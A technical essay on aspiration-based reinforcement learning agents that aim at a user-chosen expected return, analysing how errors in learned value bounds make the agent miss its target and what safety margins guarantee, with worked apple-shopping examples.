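# Safety margins for expected-return targets when value estimates are wrong

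## How an agent aims at an expected return

An aspiration-based agent is a proposed kind of AI agent that tries to bring the expected value of some measured quantity to a number its user has chosen. Most agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, try to make such a quantity as large as possible. To aim at the chosen number, an aspiration-based agent needs to know the lowest and highest expected return it can still bring about from its present situation. It treats every value between them as achievable. If both bounds are correct, a theorem guarantees that the agent hits its target exactly, on average. Outside toy problems, the agent has to learn the bounds from data and will get them somewhat wrong. This raises the questions of how much error the guarantee can tolerate, how much protection the user gains by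 leaving a safety margin at each end of the range, and how many achievable targets those margins rule out.

### Why aim at a value

People want such an agent because they distrust the quantity itself. Designers can usually measure only a proxy for what they care about, and strong optimization tends to exploit the differences between the two, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when language models are trained, the proxy score usually keeps rising while the actual quality levels off and then falls. It cites Gao and colleagues, who found that this gap grows along predictable curves as optimization gets stronger.

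Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are less hopeful about predicting when further optimization will turn harmful. They argue that a trained model always departs somewhat from its objective, and that the objective always departs somewhat from what its developer meant. Since nobody can locate the harmful point in advance, they conclude that optimization needs a principled limit. This is compatible with Gao's curves, because drawing one requires comparing the proxy with a measure of true quality, and a developer who had that measure would have little need for the proxy.

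SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research led by Jobst Heitzig, goes further and gives the agent no function to maximize. In the project's example, a climate-managing system would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. This differs from satisficing, the older idea of settling for enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends a demanding form of satisficing for AI, in which an agent must meet several thresholds at once and pursues no single objective to the extreme. Plain satisficing, though, requires only a return of at least some value, so it allows the agent to maximize, while aiming at a specific value does not.

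With a moderate target, the agent optimizes the proxy less hard, but this does not prove the agent safe. If Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point is unknown, a user cannot be sure that a particular target lies below it. The algorithm also has to do more than get the average right, because an agent can do that in disastrous ways. For example, an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial temperature could achieve the correct expected temperature by tossing a suitably weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

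### States, policies and the feasible interval

Suppose a household robot has to buy apples. In the morning it can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3; otherwise the market has closed and the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and the day is over.

A state, written s, is a situation the agent can be in, and an action, written a, is something it can do there. A model of the world gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and δ(s, a, s′), the expected gain from that transition, here measured in apples. The Total is the sum of the gains over one episode, here one shopping day. Reinforcement learning calls this sum the return, but we do not assume here that a larger Total is better.

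A policy specifies the probability of each action in every state. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, also give the policy a memory so that the agent can keep track of its current target. They assume a finite model in which no state can recur, so every episode ends and the agent can calculate backwards from the end. Their method handles several measured quantities at once. With a single quantity, its geometry reduces to intervals on a line.

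The feasible interval of a state contains every expected Total that some policy can attain from there on. Its ends are V_lo(s) and V_hi(s). An action has a feasible interval too, from Q_lo(s, a) to Q_hi(s, a), which covers what the agent can still attain once it has committed itself to that action. Four equations tie these numbers together:

V_lo(s) = min over a of Q_lo(s, a)

V_hi(s) = max over a of Q_hi(s, a)

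Q_lo(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V_lo(s′)]

Q_hi(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V_hi(s′)]

At the end of the episode, V_lo and V_hi are both 0. By definition, no policy can have an expected Total outside [V_lo, V_hi]. Every value inside the interval is attainable. One crude method, used in the climate example, is to choose randomly before the episode starts between the policy that maximizes the expected Total and the policy that minimizes it, with the probabilities set to give the desired average.

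The robot's feasible interval at the market is [3, 6]. Walking always leads there, so its interval is also [3, 6]. For the bus, both ends are multiplied by two thirds, which gives [2, 4]. Staying at home gives [0, 0]. The interval for the morning state is therefore [0, 6], with the low end from staying at home and the high end from walking.

In a world this small, the agent can compute the intervals directly. In a larger one, it needs critics, which are learned functions that estimate expected returns, one for each end of the interval. Dima and colleagues plan with a known model but note that reinforcement learning could approximate the values they need. *aspiration based q learning*, an account of an internship that Heitzig supervised, describes a learning agent that estimates both ends and the value of its own behaviour. With either method, the agent must first find out how much a maximizer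 would get, even though it is meant not to maximize.

### One step of the algorithm

The agent enters state s with a target E(s) that lies in the state's feasible interval. It then does the following.

1. It gives every available action a target of its own by clipping. If E(s) lies in [Q_lo(s, a), Q_hi(s, a)], the action's target E(s, a) is E(s) itself. Otherwise E(s, a) is the nearer end of that interval.
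2. It picks an under-achieving action a−, whose target is at most E(s), and an over-achieving action a+, whose target is at least E(s).
3. It computes p = [E(s) − E(s, a−)] / [E(s, a+) − E(s, a−)]. With probability p it chooses a+, otherwise a−. If the two targets coincide, any p will do.
4. It carries out the chosen action a and observes the next state s′.
5. It computes the relative position of the action's target, λ = [E(s, a) − Q_lo(s, a)] / [Q_hi(s, a) − Q_lo(s, a)], and sets the new target to the same relative position in the next state's interval: E(s′) = V_lo(s′) + λ · [V_hi(s′) − V_lo(s′)].

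A suitable pair always exists in step 2. The action that attains V_hi(s) has an interval reaching up to V_hi(s), so its clipped target cannot fall below E(s). By the same argument, some action has a clipped target that cannot rise above E(s). Usually many pairs qualify, so the designer can favour actions that look safe on other grounds or pick among them at random.

Clipping in step 1 limits the spread of outcomes. Suppose a simpler shopper can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple. With clipping, the target stays at one after either first-day action, so the shopper buys an apple on the second day only if it did not buy one on the first. If the agent instead transferred the target's relative position in the state's interval to each action's interval, buying nothing would get the target 0.5 and buying an apple 1.5. The agent would then buy an apple with probability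 1/2 on each day and end with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Clipping has a drawback when an action's interval lies entirely above or below E(s). The action's target is then at one end of its interval, λ is 0 or 1, and the agent behaves from there on as a pure minimizer or maximizer. Less extreme reference policies for the two ends would moderate this behavior.

Step 5 rescales the target instead of subtracting what the agent has just received, which keeps every new target feasible by construction. For any rule that passes targets on, *aspiration based q learning* sets two conditions: the gain plus the next target must average out to the current target, and the next target must be feasible. Subtraction, which it calls a hard update, meets the first condition but can violate the second. In the internship account's example, the target is 10 and the first action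 brings either 15 or 1. After 1, the remaining target is 9, which the agent attains. After 15, the remaining target is −5, which is out of reach, so the episode ends at 15. The average return is 12.5 instead of 10.

### The apples, with a target of 2.5

Suppose the robot aims at an expected 2.5 apples. Clipping sets the target to 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying. If the robot picks staying as a− and the bus as a+, then p = 1 because the bus's target equals the 2.5 apples it is aiming at, so the robot boards the bus.

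The target 2.5 lies a quarter of the way up the bus's interval [2, 4], so λ = 0.25. If the bus arrives in time, the new target lies a quarter of the way up [3, 6], which is 3.75. If it comes too late, the new target is 0. The average is 2/3 · 3.75 + 1/3 · 0 = 2.5. At the market, one pack gives 3 and two packs give 6, so the robot buys two packs with probability 0.25. A hard update would have left the target at 2.5 in both cases, where the nearest attainable values are 3 at the market and 0 at home, for an average of 2.

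Had the robot picked staying and walking as its pair, p would have been 2.5/3 = 5/6. With that probability it walks, arrives with the target 3 and buys a single pack. The two choices and the crude lottery between whole policies all average 2.5 apples, but they distribute them differently:

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between minimizing and maximizing all day | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.96 |
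| Bus, then rescaled target | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.06 |
| Mixture of staying and walking | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.12 |

The mixture's outcomes vary least, even though clipping has moved both of its actions to an end of their intervals. The bus keeps its target well inside its interval, but the uncertain timetable makes its outcome less predictable. Staying away from the ends therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable outcome, and a designer who wants both has to consider both when choosing the candidate actions.

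### Why the average comes out right

By the theorem, if the model predicts the transitions correctly and the first target lies in the feasible interval of the first state, then the expected Total equals that target. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where the only feasible value is 0 and the claim is trivial. For any earlier state, we assume that the agent fulfils any feasible target it carries into later states.

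The first half of the proof is about mixing the two candidate actions. If each action achieves its own target in expectation, the agent's expected return is (1 − p) · E(s, a−) + p · E(s, a+). The agent chose p in step 3 so that this sum equals E(s).

The second half concerns passing on. After action a, the expected gain plus the expected new target is

Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · V_lo(s′) + λ · V_hi(s′)].

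Since λ is the same for every possible next state, it factors out of the sum. By the equations for Q_lo and Q_hi, the sum then equals (1 − λ) · Q_lo(s, a) + λ · Q_hi(s, a), which is E(s, a) by the definition of λ. Step 5 leaves out the gain just received because Q_lo and Q_hi already include it.

The argument holds only if the action's two values are the true averages of gain plus next-state value, which learned critics only approximate. Even then, the target is met only on average, and the robot never comes home with 2.5 apples on any single day. A user who wants less variation between days has to ask for a small variance separately, which Dima and colleagues treat as one possible criterion for choosing among the candidate actions.

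### From a point to an acceptable interval

Few users care whether the average is 2.5 or 2.6 apples, so the algorithm also accepts an acceptable interval, the range of expected Totals with which the user would be content. For each action, the agent now takes the closest interval that fits inside the action's feasible interval and is no wider than the acceptable one. It chooses p so that the midpoints average to the midpoint of the acceptable interval, and after acting it rescales both ends, each with its own λ. Because the intervals are no wider than the acceptable one and their midpoints average to its midpoint, they combine into an interval that lies inside it. With the acceptable interval [2, 3] and the bus, the two values of λ are 0 and 0.5, so the robot carries [3, 4.5] into the market or [0, 0] back home, and these average to [2, 3]. If the model is correct and the acceptable interval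 lies within the first state's feasible interval, the expected Total is guaranteed to fall in the acceptable interval, but not at any particular point in it. An interval also gives the agent more policies to choose from on grounds of safety, because the policies that land in it generally fill a volume in the space of all policies, while those that hit one exact number form a slice without volume. If the user puts the upper end at V_hi, the agent starts out as a satisficer, but Dima and colleagues point out that in their version, where acceptable intervals can shrink along the way, it may later rule out the maximum.

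## What wrong endpoints do to the guarantee

The theorem applies to an agent that knows V_lo, V_hi, Q_lo and Q_hi exactly. A learning agent runs the same five steps on the estimates V̂_lo, V̂_hi, Q̂_lo and Q̂_hi, which can fail in two ways. The target may lie outside the true feasible interval, so that no policy attains it, or the target may be attainable but the agent misses it because it rescales between wrong intervals.

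A single wrong estimate can cause both. Suppose the robot's critic values two packs at 7 apples instead of 6. The morning interval then appears to be [0, 7], and the user asks for 6.5. No policy averages more than 6, so the robot must fall at least half an apple short on average. It reaches the market with the target 6.5, which lies seven eighths of the way from 3 to 7, so it buys two packs with probability 7/8. On average it brings home 1/8 · 3 + 7/8 · 6 = 5.625 apples, which is 0.875 short of the target. A maximizer with the same wrong estimate would always buy two packs and bring home 6.

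If neither estimated endpoint is off by more than ε, a target inside the estimated interval lies at most ε outside the true one. The unavoidable part of the miss is therefore at most ε, and a margin of ε at each end would keep the target inside the true interval. The rest of the miss comes from how the agent handles its target, and we have to go through the proof again to find its size.

### The proof with estimated ends

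What follows is our own derivation from the algorithm and proof in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the source of the single-quantity version described above, and not a published result. We assume that the agent recognizes when an episode ends and sets both endpoints to 0 there. We also assume that it takes V̂_lo(s) as the minimum of Q̂_lo(s, a) over its actions and V̂_hi(s) as the maximum of Q̂_hi(s, a) over its actions.

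The published proof first shows that every target stays feasible, a property Dima and colleagues call the invariant of their more general scheme. With estimates, the same argument shows only that every target stays inside its estimated interval. Clipping puts E(s, a) between Q̂_lo(s, a) and Q̂_hi(s, a), so λ lies between 0 and 1 and the next target lies between V̂_lo(s′) and V̂_hi(s′). Each target therefore looks attainable to the agent and the last one is 0, so a miss shows up only when somebody compares actual returns with the number the user asked for.

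The mixing in step 3 still works when the value estimates are wrong. The agent assigns the two targets itself, so it can average them correctly without knowing anything about the world. If an action later falls short of its own target, the error comes from that action, not from the mixing. Mixing only requires that the two targets bracket E(s), and the agent can always find such a pair as long as it derives the state's endpoints from its action estimates.

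It may not find one if a separate network estimates the endpoints of the state's interval, or if the user's first target lies outside the estimated interval. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), the report on the internship mentioned earlier, provides a fallback in which the program takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target. The gap between that value and the target adds to the miss.

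Passing the target on does not survive, because estimates satisfy the equations for Q_lo and Q_hi only up to a one-step inconsistency, which reinforcement learning calls the Bellman residual:

r_lo(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V̂_lo(s′)] − Q̂_lo(s, a)

r_hi(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δ(s, a, s′) + V̂_hi(s′)] − Q̂_hi(s, a)

If we put these into the old calculation, the expected gain plus the expected next target is no longer E(s, a). It comes to

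E(s, a) + (1 − λ) · r_lo(s, a) + λ · r_hi(s, a).

Now we add this up over the episode. Every intermediate target appears twice, once as the next target and once as the current one, and cancels. The last target is 0. What remains is

miss = expected sum, over all steps, of (1 − λ) · r_lo + λ · r_hi,

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that the agent itself produces. This is an equality, and if all inconsistencies are zero it reduces to the original theorem. When there are several measured quantities, Dima and colleagues replace the interval by a simplex (a triangle, for two quantities) and map its corners to the corners of the next one. The same calculation then gives a weighted average of one inconsistency per corner.

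The formula no longer contains the true ends V_lo and V_hi. A wrong estimate does no harm at a given step if it agrees with the estimates for the states that follow. In the example with 7 apples, the robot's interval for walking is wrong but agrees with its interval for the market, so the walk adds nothing to the miss. The whole miss comes from the counter, where two packs turn out to hold 6 apples, which gives 7/8 · (6 − 7) = −0.875. Dumas proves a related fact for his own version of rescaling. His upper and lower functions need not be the true maximum and minimum, as long as they enclose the value of the agent's own behaviour and the action values are true one-step averages of them.

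Each step contributes a weighted average of two errors, the inconsistencies of the upper and lower critics. A target in the middle of the interval weights them equally. Moving the target away from the upper end shifts weight from the upper critic's error to the lower critic's, which helps only if the lower critic is better at that point or the two errors have opposite signs.

### The bus with a wrong interval

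Suppose the robot's estimates are all correct, except that the critic gives the interval for the bus as [2, 5] when it is really [2, 4]. A target of 2.5 then lies a sixth of the way up the interval instead of a quarter, so when the bus arrives in time, the robot enters the market with a target of 3.5 instead of 3.75. Its average is 2/3 · 3.5 = 2.33 apples. The formula gives the same result, since r_hi = 4 − 5 = −1 and λ = 1/6. If the starting target is 3.5 instead of 2.5, λ is 1/2 and the average is 3.0.

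The table shows the expected number of apples for several wrong intervals. Whenever the bus and walking would both work, the robot takes the bus.

| Estimated interval for the bus | Target 2.5 | Target 3 | Target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] (correct) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| [2, 5] (upper end too high) | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| [2, 3] (upper end too low) | 3 | 4 | 3.5 (robot walks) |
| [1, 5] (both ends too far out) | 2.75 | 3 | 3.25 |
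| [2.5, 3.5] (both ends too far in) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three targets lie inside the true interval, so a competent policy could attain each of them on the bus, but the robot misses most of them. Targets inside the interval are biased too, so checking that a target is feasible rules out only one of the two failures.

A critic that underestimates what the bus can deliver can make the robot overshoot its target, as the third row shows. With the upper end at 3, the target 2.5 appears to lie halfway up the interval, so the robot aims for 4.5 at the market and averages 3.0. This miss of half an apple is three times as large as the miss from an overestimate of the same size, because the same target has a larger λ in a narrower interval, which gives the faulty end more weight. For the target 3, the robot purely maximizes once it reaches the market and averages 4. Only the target 3.5 avoids a miss,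 because it lies above the estimated interval, so the bus gets a clipped target of 3 and the mixing rule gives walking a probability of 1.

In the last two rows, the errors at the two ends have opposite signs. An interval that is too wide pulls the results towards the middle. One that is too narrow pushes them outwards, so raising the target by one apple raises the average by two. In both cases the robot hits a target in the middle exactly, because the two errors cancel. If both ends are one apple too high, the robot falls one apple short for every target in the interval.

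Step 5 divides by the estimated width, so a narrow interval also makes the average sensitive to small changes in the target. If the critic gives the bus the interval [3.4, 3.5], a target of 3.4 produces an average of 2, and a target of 3.5 produces 4. Because λ stays between 0 and 1, the miss from this step never exceeds the larger of the two inconsistencies, which is 1.4 apples here.

An agent that plans with a model instead of learning from experience can make the same mistake. If its model gives the bus a 5/6 probability of arriving in time when the true probability is 2/3, it calculates the interval [2.5, 5] without any arithmetic error. The target 2.5 is then the lower endpoint, so the robot buys one pack whenever it gets to the market and averages 2 apples. This is why the original theorem requires the model to predict the transitions correctly.

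### How the miss grows with the number of steps

Each inconsistency is the difference between two endpoint errors. For the upper endpoint, r_hi equals the average error of V̂_hi over the possible next states minus the error of Q̂_hi for the action just taken. If no endpoint error exceeds ε, neither inconsistency exceeds 2ε, so the miss over at most T steps is at most 2εT. The agent knows that the final state's value is exactly 0, so the last step contributes at most ε, which tightens the bound to (2T − 1)ε.

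Many learning algorithms use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a gain for every step of delay. The next state's error then enters with the factor γ, each inconsistency is at most (1 + γ)ε, and the sum over an endless episode is at most

(1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the miss can reach 199 times the endpoint error.

Real errors often do much less damage than these bounds allow. When every state in a stretch offers only one action, the relative position λ never changes. The error of each intermediate state then enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these errors cancel and only the error at the start remains. The miss is therefore at most ε, however long the stretch. The miss can grow only if the agent has choices and keeps choosing actions whose estimates are off in one direction while the estimates for the states it reaches are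 right or off in the other direction.

Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose the shopper from the first section, who can buy one apple or none each day, has 100 days and a target of 50 apples. The shopper also has a third action, which is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to buy. With n days left, the true interval for tossing the coin is [0.5, n − 0.5]. The critic estimates both ends 0.1 too low but is right about everything else, including the intervals of the states, whose ends come from always buying and never buying. The shopper tosses the coin whenever the estimated interval permits it.

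On each of these days rescaling lowers the target by 0.4, while the coin brings in half an apple on average. This difference is never corrected, because step 5 does not use the number of apples the shopper has actually received. After 83 days of coin tossing the shopper has 41.5 apples on average, but its target has fallen only from 50 to 16.8. With 17 days left, this target is above the coin's estimated upper end, so the shopper buys an apple on almost every remaining day. It ends with an average of 58.3 apples, even though no estimate was ever off by more than a tenth of an apple.

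If no inconsistency exceeds κ, the miss is at most κT, or κ/(1 − γ) with discounting. This bound would be more useful in practice than one based on the endpoint errors, because nobody can compute ε without knowing the true endpoints, whereas an inconsistency depends only on the agent's estimates and what happens one step later. Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values, adjusts each estimate towards the gain just received plus the estimated value of the next state, and the size of this adjustment is on average proportional to the inconsistency.

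### Subtracting instead of rescaling

The shopper overshoots because rescaling ignores the apples it already has. A hard update subtracts them from the target. In every single episode, the Total then equals the first target minus whatever is left at the end, and so

miss = − (expected remainder at the end of the episode).

This formula contains neither the estimated endpoints nor λ. The critics still influence the agent's actions, but their errors do not accumulate in the target. If the remaining target stays inside the true feasible interval until the end, where that interval contains only 0, the miss is zero no matter how bad the estimates were.

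The 100-day shopper shows the advantage of a hard update. With the same faulty critic, it tosses the coin until it either has its 50 apples or needs one on every remaining day. It then stops buying or buys daily, so it finishes with exactly 50 apples in every run. Similarly, suppose the robot's critic assigns walking the wrong interval, [3, 7], but its interval for the market is correct. A hard update leaves a target of 4.5 unchanged when the robot reaches the market, where it can meet that target on average, while rescaling changes the target to 4.125.

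No later step can make up for an error at the last decision. If the robot is at the market with a target of 4.5 apples and its critic estimates two packs at 7 apples instead of 6, it buys two packs with probability 3/8 instead of 1/2 and averages 4.125 apples. The remainder is +1.5 with probability 5/8, after one pack, and −1.5 with probability 3/8, after two, so the robot falls short of the target by 0.375 apples on average.

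Chance is a bigger problem, and accurate critics do not solve it. In the example from the first section, the agent averages 12.5 instead of 10 although it knows all the rewards. The formula accounts for the excess, since the remainder is −5 after a first gain of 15 and 0 after a first gain of 1, which averages to −2.5. To average 10, the agent would have to stop at a total of 5 after the poor start, if the state allowed it, to offset the excess from the lucky start. Subtraction cannot do this because it depends only on what has happened in the current episode. Rescaling balances the possible outcomes against each other, which is why the robot with correct estimates enters the market with a target of 3.75 to make up for days when the bus is late.

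On the bus, this advantage outweighs a substantial error. With a hard update, the robot averages 2 apples for the target 2.5 and 2.33 apples for the target 3.5, even with the bus's exact interval. Rescaling with the upper end overestimated by one apple gives 2.33 and 3.0, which is closer in both cases. If the critic's estimate of the upper end is 3 instead, rescaling overshoots the target 2.5 by half an apple, the same amount by which the hard update undershoots it.

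So the choice depends on the environment. A hard update is better where the agent can still correct its course late in the episode. Rescaling is better where chance can move the outcome beyond correction, as long as the critics' inconsistencies are small compared with the effects of chance. A later section covers Dumas's experiments comparing the two rules with learned critics.

### What a maximizer needs to know

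Agents that maximize often perform well even though learned critics are routinely inaccurate. Dumas explains that a deep Q-network, a maximizing agent that estimates action values with a neural network, chooses correctly as long as its estimates put the actions in the right order, while rescaling requires the values themselves. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, posted in 2025 but considerably older) makes the same point about states, whose relative order is all that matters to a greedy policy, one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) applies this idea by learning scores that rank the actions, so that it doesn't have to estimate their values accurately.

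An agent with a target needs more than a ranking of its actions. The robot can know that walking ranks above the bus, and the bus above staying at home, without knowing how far up the bus's interval 2.5 apples lies.

If the bus's upper end is overestimated at 5, a maximizer still walks, because walking is worth 6, and it loses nothing. How much error it can tolerate depends on the action gap, the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that an error of size Λ in the scores can change the greedy action only in states where the gap is at most 2Λ. In the morning, the gap between walking and the bus is two apples, so the maximizer chooses correctly as long as every error stays below one apple. The aspiration-based robot's average, however, shifts with any inconsistency, unless the errors happen to cancel.

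This also makes some techniques for improving maximizers unsuitable here. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the learning rule to widen the action gaps while preserving the optimal choice, and reports significantly better performance in experiments. But the environment determines the true gap, so a critic that estimates a wider one has the wrong value for at least one action. That error doesn't harm a maximizer, but it would directly affect how far an aspiration-based agent misses its target.

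Once errors exceed the gap, a maximizer suffers too. The classical bound dates from 1994, when Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in the values could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. They could not: if the estimated state values are off by at most ε, a greedy policy loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the optimal one. The argument considers a single step first. The greedy action looks at least as good as the best action, and the estimates for the states behind the two actions can each be off by ε, so the true difference is at most 2γε. Further losses of this kind can follow at every later step, and the discounted sum gives the bound. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive the corresponding result for errors in the action values, 2ε/(1 − γ).

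The aspiration-based agent's bound, (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), lies halfway between these two. For γ = 0.99, the three factors are 198, 199 and 200. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which restates the theorem with a proof, calls the factor of 198 pessimistic but finite. The factor is not just an artefact of the proof, because Baxter and Bartlett point to environments in which, for any ε, some estimate with that error makes the greedy policy lose the full amount. In the worst case, then, aiming at a value is hardly more fragile than maximizing. The two differ in the ordinary case, where a maximizer's errors leave the ranking of actions intact and do not reduce its return.

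The same contrast appears when we consider inconsistencies instead of endpoint errors. A lemma in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) bounds how far a greedy policy falls behind any other policy, using the expected sums of one-step errors along both policies' trajectories. Its proof drops a term that cannot be positive when the policy is greedy, so the lemma gives only an upper bound, and the actual loss may be zero even if the errors are not. The formula for the aspiration-based agent is an equality. It involves only the agent's own trajectories, but every inconsistency along them changes the average return unless another one offsets it.

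## What a margin guarantees and what it costs

A safety margin at the ends of the estimated interval can ensure that some policy attains the target, but the agent may still miss by rescaling the target between inaccurate intervals. The bounds and proofs in this section are our own and unpublished unless we name a source.

### A fixed margin at the first state

Suppose each estimated end of the first state's interval is off by at most ε, in either direction. Then V̂_lo + ε is at least V_lo and V̂_hi − ε is at most V_hi, so every target in

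[V̂_lo + ε, V̂_hi − ε]

lies in the true feasible interval. We call this the certified interval. Its width depends on how the errors happen to fall. If the true width is W, the estimated interval can already be 2ε too narrow, and the margin takes off another 2ε, so the certified width is at least W − 4ε. It is at most W, which happens when both estimated ends lie ε too far out and the margin moves them back to where they belong. For the robot's morning interval [0, 6], the certified intervals are:

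| ε | Both ends estimated exactly | Both ends ε too far in | Both ends ε too far out | Guaranteed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 5.5] | [1, 5] | [0, 6] | 4 |
| 1 | [1, 5] | [2, 4] | [0, 6] | 2 |
| 1.5 | [1.5, 4.5] | [3, 3] | [0, 6] | 0 |

The margin leaves the fewest targets when the critics are already too cautious. The user can't see which column applies, so before training the critics, they can count only on targets between V_lo + 2ε and V_hi − 2ε. With ε = 1.5, the only such target is 3.

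For a single choice between actions whose estimates are off by at most ε, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when tool-using AI agents should act and when they should hold back, bounds a maximizer's loss in expected utility by the same 2ε. The maximizer loses nothing when the estimates are exact, but the margin still removes ε from each end of the target range because the user doesn't know that they are exact.

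A user can choose a margin m smaller than ε. A target may then lie up to ε − m outside the true interval, so the unavoidable part of the miss is at most ε − m. A margin larger than ε does not strengthen the certificate. The two ends can have different margins. In the robot example, the lower end is certain because staying at home brings no apples, so it needs no margin, and the guaranteed width rises to W − 2ε. If the upper critic can only underestimate, the upper end needs no margin.

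The certificate assumes the agent can randomize. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, study an agent that takes the single action whose estimated value is closest to the target. They count a target as feasible only if some action's value matches it or comes arbitrarily close, since the attainable values may have gaps. At the market, such an agent can get 3 apples or 6, so a target of 4.5 is in the middle of the interval but 1.5 apples away from either amount.

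A certified target is feasible, but even an agent that randomizes can miss it. The critic that values two packs at 7 apples estimates the morning interval as [0, 7]. With ε = 1, the margin rules out the target 6.5, which the robot missed by 0.875 apples, and permits 6. The robot arrives at the market with the target 6, buys two packs with probability 3/4 and averages 5.25 apples, which is still 0.75 short.

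### Why the same cut fails at every step

Applying the margin throughout the episode means raising every estimated lower end by m and lowering every estimated upper end by m. This doesn't change the inconsistencies in the middle of the episode. The upper inconsistency compares an action's upper end with the upper ends of the next states, and if both fall by m, their difference stays the same. Only λ changes, so the same two errors get different weights.

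Near the end of the episode, cutting the margin from both ends of a feasible interval can leave no values in it. Buying one pack has the feasible interval [3, 3], which a margin of half an apple turns into [3.5, 2.5]. This interval is empty because its lower end is above its upper end. For the robot, this already happens in the morning, because staying at home has the interval [0, 0].

A designer could let the margin fall gradually to zero before the intervals become too narrow. Suppose the values are exact and the margin falls from m to m′ in one step. The upper inconsistency is then m − m′ and the lower one is −(m − m′), so this step adds

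(2λ − 1) · (m − m′)

to the miss. Targets in the upper half of the interval come out too high and those in the lower half too low. An agent that aims at the top of the first cut interval, V_hi − m, has λ = 1 and keeps it. By the end, the additions have summed to m and the agent has attained V_hi. The user asked for a little less than the maximum and got a maximizer.

Cutting only the action intervals is worse, because the agent moves from a cut interval to an uncut one at every step. The bias is then (2λ − 1)m per step, even if all the original values were exact. The bus with the estimated interval [2.5, 3.5] was one such step, with a margin of half an apple. With a margin of 0.1 and λ at 0.75, the bias adds up to one apple over twenty steps. The mixing rule can also fail, because once the target comes within m of the top of the state's interval, it may lie above every action's cut interval,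 and the agent then can't find an over-achieving action.

All these variants change the intervals between which the agent rescales. The alternative is to keep the intervals unchanged and restrict only the targets. But rescaling does not preserve a fixed distance from the ends, even with exact values. For example, the target 2.5 is half an apple above the bottom of the bus's interval. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is 0.75 apples above the bottom of the market's interval, and if it comes too late, the distance is zero. Rescaling does preserve proportions, so a margin must be a proportion of the interval's length to persist.

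### A relative margin

Choose a fraction η below one half. Write w for the width of the state's feasible interval and q for the width of an action's. The agent now follows two rules:

- The state's target must lie in [V_lo + ηw, V_hi − ηw].
- Each action's target is the point of [Q_lo + ηq, Q_hi − ηq] closest to the state's target.

It still computes λ from the full intervals. If the values are exact and the first target satisfies the first rule, the agent follows both rules until the end and its expected Total equals the target.

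The proof needs an over-achieving action and an under-achieving one. The action whose upper end is V_hi is over-achieving. Its lower end is at least V_lo, so its interval width q is at most the state's width w. The highest target it permits, V_hi − ηq, is therefore at least V_hi − ηw, which is at least the state's target E(s). The action's target is then at least E(s). By the same argument, the action whose lower end is V_lo is under-achieving, and the agent can mix the two in the usual way.

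Next, the action's target lies at least ηq from both ends of its interval, so λ lies between η and 1 − η. The agent places the new target at the same relative position in the next state's interval, so the first rule holds there too. Since the agent has rescaled between full and exact intervals, the original proof applies and the average is correct. The ends never cross, because an interval of width zero doesn't shrink. λ is undefined when the width is zero, but the next states' intervals also have width zero, so any λ works.

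With η = 0.1, the robot may aim at anything from 0.6 to 5.4 apples. Suppose it aims at 2.5 and again picks staying and walking as its pair. Walking now gets the target 3.3 instead of 3, so the robot walks with probability 25/33 and then buys a second pack with probability 0.1. It still averages 2.5 apples, and it no longer turns into a pure minimizer when it reaches the market. But the standard deviation of its outcomes rises from 1.12 to 1.62, because it sometimes comes home with six apples.

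If the agent uses estimates, λ still stays between η and 1 − η as long as the agent computes the ends of the state's interval from its action estimates. But this guarantees that later targets are feasible only if η times the estimated width is at least ε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the interval must be at least five apples wide, which it is in the morning but not at the market. The relative margin therefore weakens towards the end of an episode, unless the critics' errors shrink along with the intervals.

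The closest precedent is a variant that Dumas proposed at the end of his internship. It learns a lower and an upper bound by taking fixed relative positions λ− and λ+ between the lowest and highest action values in every state. The resulting margins compound over successive decisions. In one of his examples, an agent that holds the relative position λ at two successive decisions gets an expected return of 20λ². With positions 0.1 and 0.9, the bounds are 0.2 and 16.2, whereas our rule with η = 0.1 allows targets from 2 to 18. With ten such decisions instead of two, the upper bound would fall to about 35 percent of the maximum.

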